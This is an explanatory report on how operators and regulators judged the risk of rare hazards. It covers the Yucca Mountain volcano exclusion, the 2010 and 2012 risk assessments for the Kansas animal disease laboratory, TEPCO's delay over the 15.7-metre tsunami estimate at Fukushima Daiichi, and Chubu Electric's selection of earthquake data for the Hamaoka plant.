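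A claim of less than 10^-8 also needs a very reliable argument, because by Ord and colleagues' formula even a small chance of a mistake can add that much risk. The meteorite estimate can tolerate such a mistake because a crude upper bound supports it. The volcano has no comparable bound, and published estimates run up to 10^-6, so a panel mean of 0.9 × 10^-8 would have been a poor reason to leave it out.

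### The staff's verdict and a stalled project

The NRC's staff had to decide whether DOE's list was complete and whether each exclusion had an adequate technical basis. They asked DOE for further information and took its answers into account. After a court ordered the agency to resume its review, the NRC published the staff's findings on the period after closure in October 2014, as the third volume of its *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes*.

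The NRC staff concluded that DOE had shown "with reasonable expectation" that it met the rules on safety after closure (Dillon 2014, *Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says*). Their finding cites the section on performance assessments, which requires DOE to justify what it includes and excludes. "Reasonable expectation" is a deliberately modest standard because nobody can prove how a mountain will behave for a million years.

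The staff's approval was not a licence. The NRC said a decision would still need the rest of the staff's report, a supplement to the environmental study, hearings on the disputed points and a review by the commissioners. The staff published the last volumes in January 2015 and advised the commissioners not to authorise construction because DOE had not secured the land and water rights it needed, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*.

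By then the project had already stalled. DOE had called it "unworkable" in 2010 and tried to withdraw the application, and the hearings stopped the following year as the money ran out. A panel of ten experts worked on the volcanic estimate and the regulator's staff reviewed it, but because the hearings stopped, its critics have not cross-examined the people who made it before judges, as Utah's lawyers did with the retired Air Force officers.

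## Earthquakes and tornadoes at an animal disease laboratory in Kansas

Congress withheld the money to build an animal disease laboratory in Kansas until outside experts had reviewed the laboratory's risk assessment. It then made the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) redo the assessment and submit it to a second review.

DHS planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York. Scientists at the new facility would work with the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly infectious among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. The virus rarely infects people, but an outbreak can badly damage a country's livestock trade. The United States has been free of the disease since 1929, and since 1937 the law has barred research on the live virus on the mainland unless the Secretary of Agriculture permits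 it.

In January 2009 DHS chose a site at Kansas State University in Manhattan, Kansas. About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the site, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, carried out both reviews through expert committees. Congress asked the committees to judge the risk assessments, not the laboratory or the choice of site.

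### The 2010 assessment

DHS at first planned to study little besides foot-and-mouth virus carried downwind. The committee persuaded it to add other viruses and other escape routes, such as waste water, solid waste and contaminated objects, because foot-and-mouth virus had recently escaped from other laboratories by those routes.

The assessment did cover tornadoes, which are common in that part of Kansas. In June 2008 a tornado of the second-highest grade did about $20 million of damage at the university and destroyed parts of its Wind Erosion Laboratory. The National Academies committee called the tornado method "sensitive to user bias" in *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the closing chapter of its 2010 review. The result depended on the judgement of whoever ran the calculation, and the committee could not tell whether those judgements were reasonable or optimistic.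 It recommended a model that estimates the hazard without such judgements. DHS sent a revised discussion of high winds in August 2010, two months after delivering the assessment.

The National Academies review notes a fault zone just east of the town, but none of the committee's 11 findings is about earthquakes. DHS also left terrorism and other malicious acts out of its 2010 and 2012 assessments because they covered only accidents. It had estimated security risks separately when comparing candidate sites.

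DHS estimated the chance of escape for each scenario but did not add up the risk over the 50 years it expected the laboratory to operate. The committee did so using DHS's figures and found a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. That figure came from two routes, since workers could carry the virus out on objects such as clothing and tools, or in their noses and throats if they had not worn respirators.

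DHS had described the laboratory as bringing "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the disease arriving from elsewhere. This comparison resembles the argument that a facility would add little to the harm, and it needs an estimate of both risks. The committee rejected it because DHS had not estimated the risk from elsewhere. The committee needed no new data for any of this, because DHS had reported its scenarios in enough detail for outsiders to add them up.

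### The 2012 revision

Congress ordered a new assessment, and DHS delivered it in three volumes in February 2012. This time the analysts used event trees, which start with a mishap, such as a spill, and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the mishap's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives how often the virus would get out that way. For example, if a worker contaminates a sleeve once a year, the laundry procedure fails one time in 100 and the exit check fails one time in 100, the virus would leave on a sleeve once in 10,000 years.

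| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | About 0.11% |
| Equivalent chance per year | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| What the figure covers | Outbreaks from the two likeliest routes | Releases from 142 kinds of event |
| Likeliest cause | Virus carried out on objects and by workers | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The yearly chance had fallen about 1,100-fold. The drop may be larger, because the National Research Council describes the new figure as the chance of a release, and not every release starts an outbreak.

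DHS now estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely to cause a release as all the operational routes, including staff mistakes and equipment failures. If that ratio applies to the totals, natural hazards made up about 95% of the remaining risk, and the operational routes had a combined chance of about one in a million a year. That is about 23,000 times lower than the 2010 figure for just two of those routes.

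A rate that low is hard to believe. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory in Britain and caused an outbreak. At one escape in a million years, a thousand laboratories operating for a thousand years would have one escape on average. A new building should do better than older ones, but a claim of such a large improvement needs strong evidence. The committee wrote that such "vanishingly small estimates of risk" did not match experience with most modern, complex industrial systems.

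### What changed inside the calculation

Designers had finished 65% of the plans and added a hardened zone meant to keep the containment areas intact in winds of up to 228 miles an hour and against the debris they carry. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning*, a chapter of the 2012 review, the plans dealt with the earlier committee's concerns about the design, the routes for people, animals and materials were logical, and the waste calculations were conservative.

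DHS also changed a working rule, and the new assessment assumed that everyone handling infected animals would always wear a respirator. Workers without respirators had accounted for about half of the 70%. The assessment used a respirator failure rate of 2.5%, a tenth of what a published study had found for poorly fitting ones, on the grounds that the laboratory would require a good fit. One of the studies that DHS cited in support found a failure rate of around 75% among workers after Hurricane Katrina.

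The committee doubted that the laboratory would need the masks. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere do not use them, and experiments on two strains had found that showering and changing clothes stopped people from carrying the virus between animals. This evidence also weakens the 2010 figure, because it suggests that the route that accounted for half of it was less dangerous than DHS had thought. The committee did not draw that conclusion, and results from two strains are weak evidence about a virus that varies so much.

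DHS's estimates of how much virus could escape also looked low. For spills and similar accidents, the analysts assumed 36,000 infectious units per millilitre. Laboratories routinely grow the virus at 100,000 to 10 million, and sometimes 100 million, so the committee judged the assumption at least 100 times too low. For virus in the air of animal rooms, DHS used two studies of exhaled breath. It omitted at least four others that found much higher concentrations, and did not count virus from urine, faeces and feed dust.

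The 2010 assessment named human error as the most likely cause of an escape, and that year's committee agreed. In the new assessment, DHS assumed for at least one escape route that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. The committee reviewing the new assessment found little justification for this and no sign that the error rates came from published research or experience.

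The analysts then multiplied these probabilities as if every failure were independent. But a tired crew or a power cut can defeat several safeguards at once, and the event trees left out power failures. Greg Baecher, the engineer who chaired the 2012 committee, gave reporters the example of Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled several backup systems. KCUR reported that he thought DHS had underestimated the risk "possibly by many factors of ten".

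Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, their biases multiply too. If four inputs are each ten times too low, the product is 10,000 times too low, which is the same order of magnitude as the 23,000-fold drop. DHS described its inputs as conservative, but the committee found many of them optimistic.

DHS's way of averaging could also hide the worst cases. The analysts ran the model with low, middle and high values for the amount of virus, weighted the results 5%, 90% and 5%, and added them. The committee called this "purely ad hoc". For a lognormal distribution whose mean is 50 times its median, DHS's method gives only about six times the median.

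### Natural hazards too high, everything else too low

The new tornado model was much better than the old one. It estimated the probability of a strike at each wind speed, with upper and lower limits, by a method that nuclear regulators also use. DHS and the committee both warned that there were few records of the strongest tornadoes to support the estimates for the highest wind speeds.

Bieberbach and Bieringer (2014) described how the team then simulated the spread of the virus outside the laboratory under a range of typical weather, weighting each result by how often that weather occurs. *A Site-Specific Biosafety and Biosecurity Risk Assessment* (2014), a conference abstract, reports that for tornadoes the analysts picked out the weather patterns of days when tornadoes might form and combined the results with the chance of a strike.

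The weak point in the tornado analysis was the link between wind speed and the release of virus. Engineers would normally take the conditional damage probability from a fragility curve, which gives the chance that a building fails at each wind speed or strength of shaking. DHS had no such curve and assumed that no virus would escape at the design speed of 228 miles an hour and that all of it would escape at about 260 to 280, with a set pattern in between. The committee thought the building would be stronger than that, so it judged that DHS had overestimated the tornado risk.

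The National Research Council made a similar criticism of the earthquake estimate. Low buildings sway faster than tall ones, so a low laboratory is most sensitive to rapid shaking. DHS had hazard figures for shaking with periods of 0.2 seconds and one second, but it used the one-second figure. The council estimated that this overstated the frequency of the chosen level of shaking by a factor of about 20. DHS had also ignored the building's resistance to shaking, which could inflate the estimated risk by several more factors of ten.

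The committee's correction is also incomplete. The committee noted that rapid shaking, although rarer, does more damage to a low building, and that nobody could work out the net effect without a fragility curve. DHS had also left out the effect of vibration on filters, ventilation and controls, and filters can fail even if the walls stand. The committee treated vibration mainly as a matter for the designers, but it directly affects whether an earthquake would release the virus.

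DHS used pessimistic assumptions for earthquakes and tornadoes but optimistic ones for human error and equipment failure, so its assessment ranked the natural hazards as the main dangers. Conservative assumptions are usually a safe choice, but applying them to only some hazards distorted the ranking. An official who relied on it might pay for stronger walls when spending the same money on training would reduce the risk more.

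The errors also partly cancel in the total. If DHS's only mistake were overstating both natural hazards 20-fold, the true 50-year chance would be about 0.01%, a tenth of its estimate. If it understated the operational routes 1,000-fold, the chance would be about 5%. The committee believed that both kinds of error were present and concluded that the assessment understated the risk overall.

DHS did leave external hazards out of its assessment for the most dangerous viruses. The laboratory would also have rooms at biosafety level 4, the highest grade of containment, for work on the Nipah and Hendra viruses, which can kill people. For these rooms, DHS assessed only the risks peculiar to handling large infected animals. The National Research Council listed natural disasters among the omissions, so the assessment contains no estimate for a tornado striking these rooms, where an escape could do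 the most harm to people. DHS excluded such a strike by limiting the scope of the assessment, not by claiming it was too rare to matter.

The 2012 assessment discussed floods briefly but did not model them, because DHS considered the chosen site not susceptible to flooding. Much of Manhattan stands on a floodplain, about five miles from a large reservoir whose dam the Army Corps of Engineers was strengthening against earthquakes in 2010. High ground is a good reason to dismiss an ordinary river flood, but dismissing floods entirely would also require considering a dam failure.

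### A stronger building or kinder assumptions

The committee did not divide the 1,100-fold drop between the two, saying only that the more complete design "may explain some of the risk reduction". The figures allow a rough division.

Tornado-proof walls can't account for much of the drop in estimated risk, because the 70% estimate came from virus leaving with people and objects through the ordinary exits. Better changing rooms and waste systems would reduce that risk, and the new plans included such improvements, but neither DHS nor the committee measured their effect separately.

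The respirator rule is a change of procedure. Even if it had completely removed the route it addresses, the other half of the 2010 risk would still have left a chance of about 35% to 45% over 50 years. A mask that fails 2.5% of the time would cut the risk from that route at most 40-fold, far short of 23,000-fold. Most of the remaining drop must therefore have come from other safeguards or from the numbers that DHS assigned to them, including the rates of human error. The committee's criticisms suggest that much of it came from the numbers.

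The choice between the two figures mattered greatly for the decision. With the 2010 estimate of an outbreak's cost, a 70% chance means an expected loss of about $6 billion to $35 billion, while a 0.11% chance means $10 million to $55 million. The higher range is several times the price of the laboratory, which KCUR's *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess* (2012) put at $1.14 billion.

### What the reviewers could check

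The 2012 committee had far better access than most outsiders get. DHS briefed its members on the 65% plans, and they examined the design documents, visited the site and held a workshop on the method before DHS wrote the final version. In March 2012 they sent DHS questions about the finished assessment. DHS answered in writing, supplied more material and made the exchange available as an addendum. The committee still found the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects".

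The review committee had four months, and the event trees contained hundreds of inputs, so it examined a sample. It could not reproduce many results because DHS had presented its data and methods unevenly, and some values in the text conflicted with those in the tables. The only explanation DHS gave for its choice of 142 events was that it had asked experts. Detailed plans for training and emergency response did not yet exist, and the assessment relied on improvements that officials expected to make by 2020. Few comparable laboratories exist, so there was little experience to check the result against.

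The committee's instructions also barred it from producing its own estimate, so it could show that 0.11% had too little support but not what the figure should have been. Several of its strongest points came from checking the studies DHS had cited or comparing an assumption with ordinary laboratory practice, which required no estimate. A reviewer can make the same checks on any safety case that names its sources.

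### After the second review

The review came out in June 2012. Congress had appropriated $165 million for the project, and construction had been on hold pending the review. Baecher told reporters that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political decision. The two laws that ordered the reviews set no acceptable level of risk, so there was no threshold for judging even a reliable estimate.

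Both sides could find support in the review. According to Research Professional News' *Bio and agro defense facility design sound, says DHS* (2012), DHS had presented its assessment as showing that the design was "sound". The committee agreed that the plans appeared to be sound, and it warned that a poor risk assessment does not imply a poor building. On the day the review was published, Kansas's two senators and its governor issued a joint statement, which Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012) reported as a call to start building.

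The government went ahead with the laboratory, and officials held an opening ceremony in May 2023. The conference abstracts of February 2014 mention only the 2010 and 2012 assessments. They cover where the virus would travel after a release, but do not establish how likely the building is to fail in a tornado.

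## The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

The tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant with six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, are hard to judge fairly in hindsight because, unlike the estimate the Kansas reviewers judged, they were followed by an accident. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out nearly all the generators and switchgear. Workers could not keep the reactors cool, and the fuel melted in three of them.

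The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of at most 6.1 metres. The ground around Units 1 to 4 is 10 metres above the local reference level, and the flood there reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres. Less than three years earlier, engineers working for TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the same place. TEPCO's managers asked an engineering society to study the question and kept the old design height in the meantime.

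### From 3.1 to 6.1 metres

Japan had no guideline for choosing a design tsunami when TEPCO obtained its permits in the 1960s and early 1970s. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* explains that the designers used the highest level on record, 3.122 metres, which came from the 1960 earthquake in Chile, six years before TEPCO ordered the first reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society, TEPCO also lowered the site to make it easier to bring in equipment by sea. The society contrasts TEPCO's approach with American practice, which is to design for the worst natural events of the past 10,000 years, including estimated ones.

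In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. An analyst simulates the tsunami from each large earthquake known to have happened near a stretch of coast, varying details such as the position and angle of the fault to find the worst case. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) states that the results averaged about twice the highest recorded tsunami, which engineers took to be an ample margin.

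For Fukushima Daiichi, the method gave a tsunami estimate of 5.4 to 5.7 metres. TEPCO responded by raising pumps, writing procedures and making buildings more watertight, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011). In 2009 it reran the method with newer data on the seabed and the tides, and the top of the range rose to 6.1 metres.

After the accident, an IAEA team found that TEPCO had produced the 2002 figure voluntarily and that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), never reviewed it. TEPCO's experts had assumed that the nearest fault could produce an earthquake of magnitude 8.6 at most, as Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported.

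The method covered only the earthquakes on its list. That list included none along the deep-sea trench off Fukushima because the historical record contained none there, so the 2002 and 2009 figures did not account for one.

### The government's 2002 evaluation

The Pacific plate slides under northern Japan at the Japan Trench, which runs parallel to the coast about 200 kilometres offshore. In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded in a long-term evaluation of the region that a "tsunami earthquake" of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. A tsunami earthquake raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest.

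The seismologists counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None was off Fukushima, but the seismologists treated the whole trench as one zone. Three in 400 years averages one every 133 years somewhere along the trench. Each earthquake breaks only about a quarter of the trench's length, so the average for any one stretch of that length is about one every 530 years.

The evaluation's preface cautioned that data on past earthquakes were limited, and the Headquarters later graded its confidence in the location and probability of these earthquakes as C on a scale from A to D. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, reports that the Cabinet Office's disaster managers had asked for the caution. Their request concerned the Headquarters' evaluations in general, whose data varied in quality, and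 not the tsunami earthquakes in particular.

Some researchers had a rival theory that the plates off Fukushima were only weakly stuck together and slipped before enough strain could build up for a great earthquake.

### 15.7 metres

In 2006 the government revised its seismic guide. NISA told operators to check their existing plants against the new guide, including for tsunamis that could reasonably be expected, though with very low probability, during a plant's life. TEPCO's civil engineers therefore had to decide whether to adopt the 2002 evaluation, and around December 2007 they decided to do so.

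In spring 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary took the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, which had struck further north, moved it to the trench off Fukushima and simulated the resulting tsunami. The simulated water reached 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the cooling-water intakes and 15.7 metres on land just south of Units 1 to 4.

TEPCO later called this a hypothetical calculation, noting that nobody had established a fault model for that part of the trench and that the 1896 earthquake was magnitude 8.3, whereas the evaluation gave 8.2. That difference is too small to matter, because the fault typically slips only about a tenth less in a magnitude 8.2 earthquake. If the wave shrank in proportion, it would still reach about 14 metres. A new model would have had to be very different to keep the water below 10 metres.

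The company's internal response to the estimate became public only from 2017, when engineers testified in court. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reconstructs it from the court records. The civil engineers began to plan a seawall and an offshore breakwater. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department, was sceptical. He later told investigators that "academics can say it's possible as much as they like" but that this was not enough for designing things. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he was very uncomfortable with the figure and thought it unrealistic to prepare for a tsunami that high, but admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for rejecting it.

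On 31 July 2008 the engineers met Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. He decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 evaluation, and to keep the existing design height until the society answered. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart". Takao's superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". TEPCO says it made the request in June 2009, more than ten months after the meeting.

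That summer the civil engineers proposed a joint team to work on tsunami protection, since they knew about waves and seawalls but little about reactors. The company did not form one. When Sakai approached the manager responsible for the seismic design of equipment, the manager asked whether he could really take the problem to manufacturers who were already busy when the water level had not been determined, and Sakai conceded the point.

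Several senior people knew of the estimate. Muto heard of it in June 2008, and Ichiro Takekuro, an executive vice president, by June 2010, according to press accounts reposted as *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). Papers for a February 2008 meeting with the company's president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, mentioned a change in the assumed tsunami height and listed waterproofing as an option. The papers predate the 15.7 metre result, so they don't show that he knew that figure then.

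NISA had heard in 2009 about a lower estimate based on an earthquake in the year 869. It received the 15.7 metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The official in charge of earthquake safety said afterwards that he had called for a quick response. TEPCO pointed out that the government had not ordered immediate action.

### What TEPCO knew about the odds

TEPCO had also been estimating how often tsunamis would exceed a given height. Its figures drew on a survey of seismologists, tsunami researchers and the company's own civil engineers. Analysts took a weighted average of their views, much as DOE did with its volcano experts. The table gives the estimates that Okuyama found in court exhibits, a court judgment and a document released by the regulator.

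| Date of estimate | Height exceeded | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | 10 m (ground level at Units 1 to 4) | Just below 10^-5 |
| May 2006, trial for Unit 5 | 6 m | Between 10^-4 and 10^-3 |
| May 2006, trial for Unit 5 | 10 m | Between 10^-5 and 10^-4 |
| Summer 2008 | 5.4 to 5.7 m (design height) | About 10^-3 |
| Summer 2008 | 10 m | Between 10^-5 and 10^-4 |
| Summer 2008 | 13 m (ground level at Units 5 and 6) | Between 10^-6 and 10^-5 |
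| End of 2010 | 10 m | Just below 10^-4 |

These frequencies are lower than one in 530 years, as expected, because not every earthquake of the kind described in 2002 would flood the site to 10 metres, and some of the experts doubted that such an earthquake could happen there at all.

TEPCO also had evidence that such a flood would disable much of a reactor's electrical equipment. In 2006 a study group that NISA had helped to set up found this when it assumed water standing a metre above the ground around the main buildings. TEPCO describes the result as unsurprising. Most of the emergency generators, switchboards and batteries were in basements, so the probability of core damage given such a flood was close to one. The core damage frequency from tsunamis was therefore at least roughly the frequency of water above 10 metres.

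On the 2008 figures, that frequency is between 10 and 100 times the usual American limit for leaving a hazard out of a risk assessment. It also exceeds the regulator's own rough goal for reactors of one containment failure in 100,000 years. TEPCO had told the public that severe containment damage at these four units would happen 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years, but that calculation covered only internal events.

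The government's Investigation Committee found that TEPCO had judged the risk of core damage to be not high because a wave above the design height had a frequency of about 10^-4 a year. That would follow only if the plant could survive most such waves. But engineers in the department knew that a wave even a metre above the design height could stop the pumps that carried heat away to the sea, and that one a metre above the ground could cut all power.

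Part of the problem was that the knowledge was split between the civil engineers, who knew how often a tsunami might reach the plant, and the reactor engineers, who knew what the water would do. The joint team that Takao and Sakai wanted would have combined what the two groups knew.

An operator needs a reliable estimate to dismiss a hazard, and the tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi were already too high to justify doing so. TEPCO's defence is that the method for assessing tsunami risk was still under development in 2011. The estimates were rough, and the estimated frequency of a 10-metre tsunami rose about tenfold between 2004 and 2010. But if TEPCO distrusted them, the true frequency could as easily have been higher than estimated as lower.

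### The reasons for waiting

The simplest reason to doubt the 15.7-metre estimate was that no such earthquake was on record off Fukushima. If the Headquarters' rate was right, the chance of seeing none on that stretch in 400 years was e^(-400/530), or about 47%. The blank record was therefore very weak evidence that the trench off Fukushima was safe. Adding half an event to the count, as Fiely and colleagues did for solar storms, would give an estimated rate of one earthquake in 800 years.

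The theory of weak coupling was a better reason, because it offered a physical explanation for the gap in the earthquake record. But after the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, some seismologists began to doubt that past behaviour could show which trenches were incapable of great earthquakes.

Evidence from earlier centuries also suggested that 400 years was too short a period to rely on. The Jogan earthquake of 869 had left sand far inland on the coast north of the plant. In late 2008 a researcher gave TEPCO a draft model of the earthquake, and the company calculated waves of 7.8 to 8.9 metres at its two Fukushima plants, above the design height but below the ground at Units 1 to 4. TEPCO then looked for tsunami deposits along the coast. It found them up to about 4 metres above sea level in the north of Fukushima prefecture but found none in the south, from Tomioka to Iwaki. TEPCO took the mismatch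 with the draft model as a reason for more research. That was fair for the Jogan earthquake, but the mismatch had no bearing on whether a tsunami earthquake could happen closer to the trench.

Experts also disagreed. When the government's Central Disaster Management Council chose the earthquakes that local authorities had to plan for, its staff proposed putting off a decision on areas with no past record. Many members of the panel objected, but the final report kept to earthquakes that had already happened. The council's staff later explained that its choices created legal duties for others and so needed persuasive grounds. That standard is sensible for making a town rewrite its disaster plan, but a reactor operator has to consider much rarer events, and the council had not found that the earthquake was too rare to matter to a nuclear plant. TEPCO's own survey had already allowed for the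 disagreement by giving the doubters' views weight in the average.

One reason not to build a seawall and breakwater was the cost, which would have been tens of billions of yen. The company was also short of engineers, since it was still repairing another plant after a 2007 earthquake and every operator in Japan was doing the same seismic review. It would also have been hard to justify starting construction before knowing roughly how high the wall should be.

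Cost is a good argument against the seawall, but it is a poor reason for doing nothing, because there were cheaper alternatives. These also depended less on the exact height of the tsunami. The Japan Atomic Power Company waterproofed buildings at its Tokai Daini plant between December 2008 and September 2009 for 33 million yen, or about $350,000. Another operator bought a spare motor for its seawater pumps. TEPCO could have done the same, and put a generator and switchboard on higher ground. Watertight doors might fail under several metres of water, but if such measures together saved the reactors nine times in ten, they would cut the risk tenfold.

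The last reason was trust in the society's method, which the whole industry used. The method gave a real margin on coasts where the record already contained the worst kind of earthquake. At Fukushima the highest recorded level was 3.1 metres. Doubling it gives 6.2 metres, which allows for errors about known earthquakes but not for an earthquake missing from the record. Utility employees also sat on the society's tsunami committee, and TEPCO wanted the society to study an omission in the society's own method. The society could still supply a better fault model, but its existing method was not independent evidence against the 2002 evaluation.

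### What the inquiries and courts decided

The parliamentary inquiry, known as NAIIC, reported in 2012 that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It argued that TEPCO and the regulators had recognised the danger of a tsunami and had not acted. This argument did not depend on the 2002 evaluation being certain. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee was more guarded. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* attributes the accident directly to the earthquake and tsunami, and its severity to a combination of failures in prevention and response.

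Residents sued the state and TEPCO across the country. In 2017 the Fukushima District Court held that both could have foreseen the risk, according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017). In June 2022 the Supreme Court cleared the state. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reports that the judges thought the calculation based on the 2002 evaluation was reasonable. But the majority held that the real earthquake was so much larger that a wall built to fit the calculation would probably not have kept the water out.

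A month later, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, about $92 billion. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found the evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it. The court also rejected the executives' reliance on the society's method. According to CNIC's *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*, the court found that the society had compiled the method without considering whether there were earthquake sources off Fukushima.

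The criminal courts were more sceptical of the 2002 evaluation. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Katsumata, Muto and Takekuro of negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. According to CNIC's *News Watch*, the judges doubted that the evaluation was "objectively reliable", asked whether it was reliable enough to require TEPCO to halt the reactors, and made no finding on cheaper precautions. The acquittal is therefore consistent with the view that TEPCO should have waterproofed its buildings.

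The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final in March 2025, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). Katsumata had died in 2024. According to Newsday, the court considered a tsunami of that size unforeseeable.

In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the damages award. It held that the experts' predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

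The courts are right that nobody predicted the 2011 earthquake. It broke several sections of the plate boundary at once, which neither the 2002 evaluation nor the Jogan model included. The 15.7-metre estimate was close to the actual flood height partly by luck, and the match does not prove the evaluation correct. However, to take precautions TEPCO needed to foresee only that water might rise well above 10 metres, because the switchboards in the basement faced much the same risk whatever caused the wave.

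The burden of proof also differs. Prosecutors had to prove that the executives were negligent, and shareholders had to show a breach of duty. In a safety case the operator bears the burden, as the Skull Valley consortium did in Utah. TEPCO therefore had to show why the plant was safe without allowing for the evaluation, even if the evaluation was unproven.

### Postponing a decision

The High Court's ruling depended on urgency, which concerns whether a response to a hazard can be postponed. Postponing a response differs from dismissing the hazard, because an operator who dismisses a hazard makes a claim about it that a reviewer can check. Muto made no such claim in July 2008. He kept the design height unchanged pending the society's report, so the plant went on running as if the earthquake were impossible while TEPCO officially treated the matter as open.

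TEPCO's later defence was inconsistent. In 2012 the company described 15.7 metres as an unrealistic height "with no probability", yet it had asked for a study because it could not rule out the earthquake.

A manager could reasonably have accepted the risk of waiting a short time for a better estimate. Two years and seven months passed between Muto's decision and the tsunami. At 10^-4 a year, the chance of water above 10 metres in that time was about 0.03%. Even if every earthquake in the Headquarters' one-in-530-years estimate had brought water that high, the chance would have been about 0.5%.

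The wait had no fixed end, however. In December 2010, TEPCO's internal schedule put the final report of its seismic review, which was to cover tsunamis, between fiscal years 2011 and 2015. Any construction would have come later. Over ten years the two figures rise to about 0.1% and 2%. Regulators were postponing the subject as well. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the government's committee on nuclear safety goals, told the Investigation Committee that the safety goals committee never discussed tsunamis. He had intended to include external events in the second round of the plants' periodic safety reviews, ten years after the first.

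The missing water level also delayed work that did not depend on it, as Sakai found when he approached the equipment designers. TEPCO's decision to wait would have been much easier to defend if it had set a deadline and installed some interim protection, such as waterproof doors and a generator on higher ground. TEPCO would also have needed to give a written reason that NISA could examine. NISA did not see the 15.7-metre estimate until the last week of the delay, so for almost all of that time it could not ask why TEPCO was still waiting.

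## Selected earthquake data at the Hamaoka nuclear plant

Staff at Chubu Electric Power ran large numbers of earthquake simulations for the Hamaoka plant and showed the regulator only the ones that suited them. The plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, stands where seismologists expect a great earthquake on the Nankai Trough, and all its reactors have been shut since 2011. Chubu Electric applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. In September 2023, the Nuclear Regulation Authority accepted the company's estimate of the worst shaking. In January 2026, the company admitted that the estimate might be too low because staff had selected the data.

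No Japanese operator can dismiss earthquakes altogether, but the operator decides how strong the shaking in its safety case has to be. If it sets that figure too low, the safety case leaves out every earthquake that would cause stronger shaking, just as if the operator had wrongly dismissed them.

### How engineers set the design shaking

The design shaking is the strongest ground motion that engineers check a plant's buildings, pipes and equipment against. They give its peak in gal, a unit of acceleration. Gravity is about 980 gal, so sideways shaking that peaks at 1,200 gal reaches about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.

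*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026), an article for CNIC, describes two common ways to calculate this ground motion. The simpler one calculates the shaking from the earthquake's size and distance, using a formula fitted to records of past earthquakes. The other simulates the fault breaking patch by patch and calculates how the ground at the plant would move from moment to moment, a result engineers call a wave.

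An earthquake simulation needs details that nobody can know in advance, such as exactly where each patch of the fault starts to radiate. The computer fills these in with random numbers, so two runs of the same earthquake give different waves. Chubu Electric told the regulator in January 2019 that it ran 20 simulations of the same earthquake with different random numbers and calculated a response spectrum for each, a curve showing how hard the wave would shake structures that sway at different speeds. It averaged the 20 curves and chose the wave closest to the average as the representative wave for that earthquake. To measure closeness, it added up the differences for north-south, east-west and vertical movement.

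The company did this for 225 cases. Each combined an earthquake with a set of assumptions, such as where the break begins, how steeply the fault slopes and how much stress it releases. These assumptions make the method cautious. Choosing the average run adds no caution, because about half the waves the same earthquake could produce are stronger. Kamisawa thinks the averaging is too rough for judging whether a plant is safe.

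The design shaking for Units 1 to 4 consisted of some individual simulated waves and a smooth curve, produced by the simpler method, that peaked at 1,200 gal horizontally. The regulator broadly approved this design shaking in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

### Choosing a set, then building one

*浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026) is Chubu Electric's own account of what its staff actually did. The company sent the report to the regulator and the industry ministry on 31 March 2026.

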